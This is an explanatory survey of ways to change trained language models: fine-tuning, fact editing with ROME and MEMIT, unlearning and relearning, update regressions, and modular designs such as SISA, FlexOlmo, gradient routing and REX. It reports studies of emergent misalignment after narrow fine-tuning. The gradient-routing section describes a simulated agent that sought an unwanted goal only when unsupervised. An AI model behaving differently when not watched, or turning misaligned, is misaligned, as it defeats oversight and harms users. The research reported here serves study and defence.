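Developers usually train a model to perform well, without making its weights easy to change later. If the model then gives wrong answers, reveals private information or treats people unfairly, they can train a new one, which is slow and expensive, or try to alter the existing weights. Researchers have tested three ways of altering weights, which the table describes.

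| Method | What the developer computes | What counts as success | How experimenters look for side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Many small changes to weights that make the wanted outputs more probable | The wanted behaviour on new examples | Unrelated prompts and broad tests of ability |
| Model editing | A change to a few tables of weights that ties a subject to a new fact | The new answer, however the user words the question | Unrelated facts and broad tests of ability |
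| Unlearning | Changes that worsen performance on material to forget and preserve it on material to keep | Performance like that of a model that never saw the material | The material to keep, broad tests and the ability to learn new tasks |

Research on model editing has standard names for these checks. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can't say whom the photographer Grete Stern married. Reliability is how often the corrected model gives the new answer, Horacio Coppola. Generalization is how often it still does when the question is reworded as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Locality is how well the correction preserves unrelated answers, such as the date of a London clock tower. Portability is whether the model can reason from the new fact, such as by saying what Stern's husband did for a living.

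### Fine-tuning as a repair

To fine-tune a model, a developer collects examples of the desired behaviour. For each example, a program computes the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired answer. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this until the desired answers are probable. The loss does not measure whether answers that should stay the same have changed, unless the developer adds examples of those too.

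Fine-tuning a model on one prompt can also change its output on another, as in this example with two weights. Suppose prompt A's score is the sum of both weights, and prompt B's score is the first weight alone. If a developer fine-tunes the model to raise A's score by 2, each weight rises by 1, because both contribute equally to A. B's score therefore also rises by 1, which the developer did not intend.

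Yang and colleagues compared a fine-tuning method, FT-M, with five specialised editing methods. They took 19,249 general-knowledge questions from three existing collections and corrected models on questions the models had got wrong. When each correction was made to a fresh copy of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, FT-M succeeded 61.1% of the time, more often than any of the specialised methods. They then made 1,000 corrections in a row to a single copy. It still gave 53.1% of the corrected answers, but its locality score, which measures how often answers to unrelated questions stay the same, was only 7.2%. On the newer Llama-3-8b, the two figures were 22.9% and 0.4%. Fine-tuning can therefore fix many individual errors, but repeated corrections in this form badly damaged the model's answers to other questions.

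### Narrow training, broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the training examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts an experiment, reported in 2025, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write code with security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, ones at odds with what its developers intended, to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

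Later experimenters replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and found the effect in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes that the smallest possible low-rank adapter, with *r* = 1, could produce this broad effect through a very small change to the weights.

Rates of misalignment after fine-tuning are high in some setups. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts outside their training topics, with eight answers to each. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice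 raised its misaligned rate from 0 to 40.7%. The experimenters then tried to correct the model by adjusting its internal activity as it ran, without changing its weights. Two versions of this technique lowered the rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

Other experimenters have had trouble reproducing the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect appeared but depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, training on a handful of good examples seemed to remove the misalignment. The experimenters later found that this apparent repair came largely from differences in response length, and after they evened out the lengths, further training could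 make the models misaligned again. A developer who tests a repair only once could be misled in the same way.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured rate of misalignment also depends on a small set of questions, on who or what judges the answers, and on the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Some tests also fail to separate misalignment from a loss of ability. The researchers compared 8 models and 13 training sets on 8 kinds of bad behaviour. Models with similar overall rates could behave very differently, so a single percentage is a poor basis for deciding what to fix.

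These experiments used harmful examples on purpose, so the rates don't apply to a careful repair. They are still relevant because a developer making a repair may not notice what else the model learns from the training examples. The damage may be predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test prompts before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Until such predictions are reliable, a developer who fine-tunes a model to fix its medical advice also has to check how it talks about money and power.

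### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Two influential model-editing methods, ROME (Kevin Meng and colleagues, 2022) and MEMIT (2023), try to avoid these broad effects by first finding where a model stores a fact.

ROME's inventors first had to locate the fact. They gave a model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and recorded its internal activity as it produced "Paris". Next they added noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought the answer back. The most important pieces were in the middle layers of the network, in components called feed-forward layers, at the last word-piece of the subject's name.

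ROME treats a table of weights *W* in such a layer as a lookup device. A list of numbers *k*, the key, represents the subject, and multiplying it by *W* gives another list *v*, the value, from which later layers draw the facts. To move the tower to Rome, the program finds a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Rome". It then replaces *W* with a new table that turns the tower's key *k*\* into *v*\*, while disturbing the values of ordinary keys as little as possible. The new table is

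*W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

where *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying this table by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*.

The two-weight model illustrates the role of *C*. Suppose ordinary text uses the first weight much more heavily than the second, so that *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula then puts most of the change on the less-used second weight, raising it by 1.8 and the first by 0.2. Prompt A's score still rises by 2, but prompt B's rises by only 0.2, compared with 1 under fine-tuning.

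MEMIT extends the idea to many facts by computing the changes for a whole batch of edits together and spreading them over several layers. Both methods still leave some disturbance, which can add up. If each of 1,000 unrelated edits shifted B's score by 0.2, up or down at random, the typical total shift would be 0.2 × √1,000, or about 6.3, which is three times the change the developer wanted for A.

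### Tests of edited models

Model-editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT had seemed to work about 96% of the time in the usual tests. Yang and colleagues tested six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat under conditions closer to ordinary use and found an average success rate of 38.5%. Success rates ranged from 1.2% for GRACE to 61.1% for FT-M, with ROME at 58.5%.

Two features of the older tests caused most of the gap. The testers fed the model the correct answer word by word as it replied, so an early mistake couldn't lead to further ones. They also cut off its reply at the length of the correct answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, and then kept repeating his name. On Llama-3-8b, ROME scored 95.4% when the experimenters cut replies to the right length and 47.8% when the model had to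 stop by itself. Adding instructions to the prompt narrowed the difference, with scores of 78.3% and 55.6%. A company could filter out some of the repetition, so its product might do better than the model did in these tests, but no filter can identify the right length for every answer.

A single edit did little harm to unrelated answers, but repeated edits caused problems. This matters because a company that corrects its model this way will receive new complaints every week. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%, and ROME and MEMIT managed no more than 0.2% on any of the three models. GRACE, which keeps its edits in an external module, preserved every unrelated answer. That result means little by itself, because an editor that changes nothing would do the same, and at most 2.2% of GRACE's corrections worked.

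Yang and colleagues also used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five groups of 20. The first group worked well initially but deteriorated as they added later groups. MEMIT did best when they made all the edits at once, but a company can't include edits for complaints it hasn't received yet.

When a developer edits one fact in a model, related facts should stay consistent with it. If the location of a company's head office is changed from Paris to Rome, the office's country and time zone should match the new city. ROME's formula links one subject to one new value, so whether related facts change depends on the rest of the network. Yang and colleagues did not test this property, called portability, because they were studying how to update knowledge, not reasoning. It is a harder test than the ones they used, and even on simple rewordings, average success in their single-edit tests was only 35.1%,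 compared with 38.9% for the original wording.

Newer editing methods can make more edits before the model deteriorates. *HiEdit* (2026) shows that earlier methods sharply reduced general ability after 5,000 edits, while general ability remained strong after 20,000 edits with its own method. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that several methods held up through 10,000 edits once the experimenters added a penalty for interfering with earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also reaches 10,000, using a procedure that makes sequential edits equivalent to a batch edit. These are substantial improvements over the methods of 2022 and 2023, but the methods' own inventors reported them, and a model that keeps its general ability may still fail to give the corrected answers in conversation. The gains also don't extend to every kind of model. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in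 Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply after only 50 edits to models that handle both images and text.

Editing can also do damage that no standard check detects. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, studied what happens when an edited model is given documents that contradict what it has learned, as often happens in products that use stored documents. He made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then asked it about facts he had not edited. For each question, he compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer it had learned and the answer in the document. A good model should rely on some documents and reject others.

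One of his methods trained a small adapter on each correction in turn, with cautious settings. Afterwards the model scored 62.75% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the same as before. But it had become worse at identifying when a document was reliable. In a test with a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%, and with MEMIT it fell to 45.4%. Random changes to the weights, of the same overall size as the edits, had almost no effect on this ability, so the damage came from something specific to editing.

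The test exaggerates ordinary conditions because every question came with conflicting documents. The result also comes from one researcher's preprint, and on a second model the size of the effect varied more than threefold with the order of the edits. It still matters for the layered products described earlier. If an operator edits the weights to correct some facts and relies on stored documents for others, the edits could make the model worse at using the documents.

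Anand also found that, with the settings the methods' publishers recommend, 1,000 edits reduced the model's MMLU accuracy to chance level in three of the five combinations of model and method he tried. The usual measure of edit success remained at 100% throughout and locality also looked normal, so a developer who relied on those two measures would have released the model without noticing the damage.

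### Removing knowledge or suppressing it

Unlearning requires a set of examples to forget and another to retain. A common approach minimises the model's loss on the examples to retain minus a multiple of its loss on the examples to forget, so that its performance drops only on the latter. A method called RMU instead disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted material. With either method, the experimenter then tests whether the model fails to answer questions about the unwanted material but still answers other questions normally.

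When a model stops answering questions about something it was trained to forget, the knowledge may have been removed or only suppressed. Removal takes the knowledge out of the weights, leaving the model much like one that never saw it, while suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights but stops the model from producing it. The difference matters to people who asked for their personal data to be deleted or who worry about dangerous knowledge. Further training can help distinguish the two, because a model should recover suppressed knowledge faster than it could learn it for the first time.

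*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares how quickly models learn material that their developers had tried to remove or keep out. A model that had unlearned the material with RMU matched an ordinary model on it within 50 steps of further training. A model whose developers had filtered the material out before training needed 350 steps, as did one whose developers had prepared for the deletion during training. The RMU model's faster relearning suggests that it had retained much of the knowledge.

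According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), studies consistently find that models can quickly regain much of what they had unlearned. This can happen unintentionally. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that later training weakened the unlearning even when it concerned unrelated subjects, though related material did more damage. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports that harmless fine-tuning can bring forgotten content back. Earlier research reviewed in *EvoMU* (2026) found that storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, can also undo some of the unlearning. Developers who make a model unlearn something therefore need to test for it again after every later change to the weights.

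With some unlearning methods, retraining restores less of the removed knowledge. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests one on models that answer questions about images. Retraining on a fifth of the forgotten data raised accuracy on the forgotten items only from 29.3% to 30.6%, though using more data restored more. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents an addition to existing methods for text models that reduces the return of knowledge but doesn't prevent it. Both results come from the methods' inventors, and an attacker, or a later update by accident, could restore more through training they didn't try.

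Resistance to relearning may also make a model harder to change in other ways. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) shows that two models can be equally slow to relearn forgotten material while one of them is much worse at learning new tasks. In that model, part of the apparent success of unlearning is a general loss of the ability to learn. This is a problem for a developer who expects more unforeseen consequences, because the next repair may depend on that ability.

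Suppression may be good enough while the developer holds the only copy of the weights and controls all further training. But once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and other people can alter them.

### New errors after an update

Developers often make many changes at once by releasing a new version of a model. The new version may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well. Suppose a developer tests both versions on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 850 right, but the new one fails on 60 of the cases that the old one got right.

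| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen by 5 percentage points, the net result of 110 gains and 60 negative flips. If the two versions' errors had been unrelated, the new version would have failed on 15% of the 800 cases the old version got right, or 120. The update therefore broke fewer working cases than expected by chance, but users who relied on the 60 it broke would still have reason to complain.

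Papers report the 60 cases that only the old version got right as a share of different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides them by all 1,000 cases, for a negative flip rate of 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the 800 cases that the old version got right, for a rate of 7.5%. The compatibility score is the share of those 800 that the new version also gets right, which is 740, or 92.5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the 60 by the new version's 150 errors, so 40% of those errors are on cases the old version got right. Two published rates can be compared directly only if they use the same denominator.

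Negative flips, in which an updated model gets wrong what the old one got right, are common. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in text classifiers after even very small changes to training. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studied replacing the base model under a task-specific adapter and retraining the adapter to match. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, from 72.74% to 72.91%. Negative flips occurred on 10.27% of the questions, but slightly more new successes offset them.

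Developers can reduce such losses by training for compatibility. Echterhoff and colleagues train the new adapter further, keeping it close to the new model where it predicts the next word-piece correctly and pulling it towards the old model where it doesn't. This cut the negative flips in the Llama example by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. They acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from combining what two models know. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such case negative flips rose slightly. A simpler technique averages the old and new weights. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that this gave up to three times fewer negative flips in text classification while keeping the gain in accuracy.

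Some apparent flips are noise, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each version 2,000 exam-style questions, ten times each, and counted only changes too large to be ordinary variation. From Llama 3 to 3.1, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, improving on 11.0% of questions and falling on 10.3%. The update from Qwen 2.5 to 3 also produced many losses, but no more than a shuffled comparison could produce by chance. For the Llama pair, asking each question only once would have missed 42% of the real changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged would have been false alarms.

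The real losses varied by subject and model. Llama 3.1 improved in law, psychology and economics and got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 got worse in law. A physics teacher and a lawyer could therefore have opposite experiences of the same update, and neither could predict theirs from the average change.

If software could recognise likely negative flips, it could send those requests to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested this on updates to models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions, but measures of disagreement between the two versions helped more often on difficult mathematics and code. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of the three examples they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. The old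 model corrected some answers but got others wrong that the new one would have got right. Keeping the old version available is still useful for rollback, but running both takes more computing power and so far appears to add little accuracy.

### When a more accurate model makes people do worse

Negative flips do additional harm when people have learned where they can rely on a system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has found that a program's predictions are dependable for elderly patients. An update raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for those patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors and keeps trusting the predictions.

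One experiment used an online game in which paid participants decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Participants could accept the advice, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and earn nothing for that object. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares, that participants could learn with practice.

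After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some participants, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, it introduced errors on objects where Marvin had been reliable. Participants whose update only removed errors did better than those with no update, but those whose update introduced new errors did worse, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again.

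The payments help to explain why. A participant who knew the original pattern would accept the 80% of answers that were right and earn an average of 3.2 cents an object. Suppose the update made Marvin more accurate but moved all of its errors, now 15% of objects, into the area the participant trusted. A participant who kept to the old rule would accept right answers on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%, and average earnings would fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents an object.

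The experiment imposed a severe penalty for trusting a wrong answer, to imitate high-stakes work. Where mistakes do little harm, the higher accuracy could easily outweigh the confusion. The game also gave participants immediate feedback. A doctor may not learn for weeks whether a prediction was wrong, so relearning could take longer than it did in the experiment.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates, using data on reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second was always more accurate overall, but in one comparison on hospital deaths it was right on only 40% of the cases the first had got right. They then added a penalty to the training loss for every error on a case that the old model had got right. A moderate penalty improved compatibility while reducing accuracy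 only slightly. Pushing for much higher compatibility reduced accuracy more, so the developer has to choose how much improvement to give up for the sake of people who know the old system.

### From test sets to live products

In a live product, some cases come up far more often than others. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose the 60 negative flips represent 12% of real requests and the 110 gains represent 5%. Accuracy for users would then fall by 7 points, even though it rose by 5 points on the test. A developer can correct for this by weighting each test case by how often similar requests appear in usage records, but only for kinds of use the records already cover.

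Test sets also include the correct answers, so Yang and colleagues knew whom Grete Stern had married before they edited the model. In a case like the lender's, people would first have to notice the problem and settle what a correct decision would be. Editing experiments begin after both steps, so they don't measure how long those steps take. Compatibility scores have a related weakness where values have changed, because a new version scores higher when it repeats decisions that people used to consider right.

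Most of the experiments on editing and updates used open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion weights, partly because some measurements require access to a model's internal workings. Commercial products often use larger models, along with instructions, documents and filters that may hide a fault in the weights or make it worse. Larger models could be more or less prone to the problems found in these experiments. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, for example, emergent misalignment appeared mainly in the largest models. Establishing how often updates cause trouble for users requires measuring products in use, as researchers have done for changes in ChatGPT.

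## Experiments on models built from separable parts

Finished models are hard to change partly because the same components serve many purposes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes switching off single attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads are small components that pass information between words, and this model has 1,024 of them. Without one particular head, the model's average score on 13 tests fell from 70.3 to 29.1, and its school mathematics score from 78.5 to 1.2. This was one of a few heads that most of the tests relied on, so losing a typical head would matter far less.

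Ordinary training can also put conflicting abilities in the same part of a model. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, prove this for a simplified model with two tasks. Removing certain heads improves the model's performance on one task and harms its performance on the other.

Designers can instead divide a model before they train it, much as the UrbanSim team divided its simulation. They then know which part to delete, replace or correct, if the change they need matches one of the parts.

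### One model for each shard of the data

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. If a company has trained a model on the data, the surest remedy is to train the model again without it, which is expensive. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper arrangement called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

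1. The developer divides the training data into separate shards, with each example in only one.
2. The developer trains one model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing.
3. Within a shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, before each new slice.
4. To classify something, the system runs every model and takes a majority vote.
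5. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint saved before its slice and retrains that one model from there.

The deleted example then has no influence on the weights, which is a stronger guarantee than unlearning applied to a finished model can offer. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that this guarantee holds when people choose what to delete without regard to the model's behaviour, but may fail when they request deletion because of something the model revealed. Choosing the shards independently of one another extends the guarantee to those requests.

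With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. A given shard escapes a random deletion with probability 1 − 1/*S*, where *S* is the number of shards, so a batch of *K* deletions affects on average

*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*)

shards. For 20 shards and 20 deletions, this is about 12.8. For 60 deletions it is about 19, so the developer has to retrain nearly everything. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the saving had gone once there were more than about three requests per shard. Slicing helps less, since it can make a single deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average.

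The SISA experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Compared with retraining from scratch, SISA was 4.63 times faster on shopping records, 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Much of the difference comes from the number of deletions, which was 8, 18 and 39 respectively. By the formula, these would affect about 7, 12 and 17 of the 20 shards. With 4 deletions from a smaller version of ImageNet, SISA was 8 times faster.

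Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points for the shopping records and house numbers. On ImageNet, the share of photographs whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, because each model saw too few examples of each class. Averaging the models' confidence instead of counting votes recovered some of the loss. Starting every model from one already trained on public data helped more, reducing the top-five loss to less than a point in a test with 100 classes and 10 shards. However, SISA cannot delete anything from the public data used this way.

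SISA also needs more storage and more computing power in use. The tested arrangement could leave 1,000 saved sets of weights, and the system has to run 20 models to answer each question. Voting works only for questions with a fixed list of answers, so *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) combined outputs in other ways, such as adding up the models' separate counts. A chatbot could average 20 models' probabilities for each next word, but running them all would take a lot of computing power.

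Deleting data for privacy also conflicts with rollback. If a company keeps the earlier model in case the new one fails, it still has a model trained on the data it promised to erase.

### Knowledge in a replaceable store

A developer can avoid retraining by keeping some knowledge out of the weights. In *SILO Language Models* (2023), Sewon Min and colleagues trained the weights on text in the public domain or under permissive licences, and put legally riskier text, such as copyrighted books, in a separate store that the system searches as it writes. If an author objects, the operator can delete the book from the store.

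One way to use such a store is to combine two predictions of the next word:

*p* = *λp*ₛ + (1 − *λ*)*p*ₘ

Here *p*ₛ is the probability that a word follows, estimated from similar passages in the store, *p*ₘ is the probability from the model's weights, and *λ* sets how much the store counts. If *λ* is 0.5, and a name that appears in only one book has a probability of 0.8 from the store and 0.02 from the weights, the combined probability is 0.41. Once the operator deletes the book, it falls to 0.01. But if the developer had also trained the weights on the book, so that *p*ₘ was 0.6, the combined probability would still be 0.30 after deletion, because deleting a book from the store doesn't remove its effect on the weights.

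Many later systems instead copy the retrieved passages into the model's input. This works with almost any language model, but it requires a search for every request and gives the model a longer input to process. The result also depends on how well the model uses the documents, and Anand found that editing the model's weights can make it worse at this.

A model can use information in its input that it never learned in training, so an operator who removes dangerous knowledge from the weights also has to control the input. *Beyond Data Filtering* acknowledges that users could supply the missing information themselves, and treats removal as one safeguard among several.

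### Adapters and independently trained experts

A store can supply a model with facts, but the model probably needs training to learn a skill such as solving equations. Developers can train such a skill into one of the detachable adapters described earlier.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested adapters on a model with 800 million weights. The researchers trained the base model on general text, then trained a separate adapter on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With accurate labels, the adapters kept the wanted subjects and excluded the others about as well as training a separate model for each. When only some of the specialist text was labelled, adapters did much worse than the researchers' own method, described below. The base model had been trained on the unlabelled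 text, so detaching an adapter couldn't remove what it had learned from that text. The paper also cites evidence that adapters may be too small to learn as much as a model learns in its main training.

The Allen Institute for AI led the development of FlexOlmo, a language model with larger removable parts. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses which ones process each word. Developers usually train the experts and the router together, but in *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each dataset owner can train an expert separately, without sharing the data.

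The researchers began with a public model of 7 billion weights. For each dataset, they copied the public model's blocks to make a new expert, then trained the copy alongside the unchanged original so that it learned to work with the public expert. They also trained one row of the router for each expert, to recognise the text that the expert should handle. To assemble the model, they put the experts side by side and stacked the rows. An operator can leave out a dataset by removing its expert and row, with no further training.

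The full version combined the public expert with seven others and had 37 billion weights. Its average test score was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

A smaller version with four separately trained experts scored 47.8. A conventional mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5, but used about twice as much computation. With equal computation, and so half the data, the conventional model scored 46.3. The separable design was therefore competitive for a fixed amount of training computation but learned less from the same data. A version with three experts beat a comparable model of 7 billion weights by 3 points, but needed 2.5 times the computation for each answer.

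The parts must be compatible for this approach to work. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without the public one alongside, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, only slightly above the public model's 36.9 on the same tests. Everyone who contributes an expert therefore depends on the same public model, and will probably have to retrain their expert if the maintainers replace that model.

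After an owner withdraws an expert, people who have already downloaded it can also still extract a small share of its training text. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether any of ten attempts reproduced the next passage almost word for word. The mathematics expert did so for 1.6% of the documents, the combined model for 0.7%, and a public model not trained on them for 0.1%.

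### Training a capability into chosen weights

Adapters and independent experts keep subjects apart by training them separately, while gradient routing does this within a single training run. For each example, training computes a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight to reduce the model's error. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues block part of that adjustment for selected examples. If examples about viruses can change only certain weights, most of what the model learns about viruses should end up there, and a developer can remove it by deleting those weights.

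In a first experiment, researchers trained a model of 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories about forests. They added extra components to the model, directed most of the learning from forest stories into them, deleted them after training, and briefly retrained the rest to repair the damage. When the researchers had labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed more than leaving the labelled stories out of training. It also made the model perform worse on other stories, and the drop grew with the amount of text whose learning they redirected.

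The same method was less selective on a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues redirected 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and then deleted the chosen weights. The model's loss rose by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the deleted weights had clearly also been used for other subjects. They then repaired the model and retrained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. Loss remained 0.18 above its original level on the dangerous biology texts and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, which shows that some of the removal had lasted.

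The technique works better than the labels alone would suggest because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once some weights specialise in a subject, the model also uses them on unlabelled examples of that subject, so it learns less about the subject in its other weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* measured this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. The researchers left about 144 million word-pieces of Spanish unlabelled, then deleted the weights reserved for Spanish. The Spanish left in the other weights was equivalent to ordinary training on about 965,000 word-pieces, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest one compared had only 64 million weights.

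The researchers then trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small share of its components for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the weights in those components. During training on some of the other articles, the researchers switched those weights off so that the model learned to work without them. As mentioned earlier, this model relearned the deleted material no faster than a model trained on filtered data. On general subjects, the finished model performed about as well as an ordinary one trained with 5% less computation.

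Filtering costs less than that, but the developer must decide what to leave out before training. With reserved weights, the developer can publish a model without biology knowledge, keep the full version for medical researchers, and change either decision later.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects in one model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. The developer chooses how often. Updating the shared weights more often makes the model better at the subject but makes the subject harder to remove.

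Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories with four removable topics, and scored each model by the share of ordinary training that would have given the same result. On the general stories, GRAM scored 0.94, meaning it did as well as an ordinary model after 94% of its training. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. On topics that the operator chose to keep, GRAM scored 0.95 and the filtered models 0.96. GRAM came close to the filtered models' results with one training run instead of five. Its four modules can be combined in 16 ways, and the researchers found that switching on several at once did no harm. GRAM also closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights.

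Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent to move around a small grid containing two kinds of goal, only one of which they wanted it to reach. They could see which goal it had reached in only some of the runs. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the unwanted goal when supervised and sought it when unsupervised. With gradient routing, they directed what the agent learned about each goal into a different module, then used only the module for the wanted goal. When 5% of the goals were supervised, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision. The method works only if the remaining module can act sensibly by itself, which Cloud and colleagues don't expect in general.

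### Moving knowledge into removable parts after training

All these methods require a decision before the main training run, a serious drawback for a developer who wants to respond to surprises. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to create the boundary afterwards in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Their method, REX, starts with a finished mixture-of-experts model and moves hazardous knowledge into new experts that the developer can remove.

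REX first finds the experts that the model uses much more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It copies eight of them in each layer and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, and the model processes ordinary text without them. The router also learns to send the two kinds of text to different experts. The developer then deletes the copies and uses RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, to remove hazardous knowledge left in the model.

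REX reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights on a test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad test, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Putting the removed experts back raised accuracy on the biology test to 80.8%, so the developer could release the version without them to the public and still offer the full version to authorised users.

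Removing the experts produced only part of the drop in accuracy. On another model, Intern-S2, the removal reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the cleanup then lowered it to 29.6%. REX is therefore partly a form of conventional unlearning, with some of the same weaknesses.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge returned after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material. On Qwen3.5, accuracy on the hazardous test rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. On Intern-S2, it rose from 29.6% to 55.0% with REX. The comparison favours REX in one respect, because the researchers put its removable experts back for the fine-tuning, where they could absorb what the model learned about biology, and took them out again afterwards. The results therefore apply to a developer updating its own model, but not to a stranger fine-tuning the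 public version, which no longer has those experts.

### Concepts that a person can correct

Sometimes people want to correct the reason for a model's decision without removing any knowledge. A concept bottleneck model lets them correct some of its reasons. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues used the example of grading arthritis from knee X-rays. The developer lists the concepts that matter, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and labels them in the training images. One part of the model then estimates each concept from the image, and another calculates the grade from those estimates alone.

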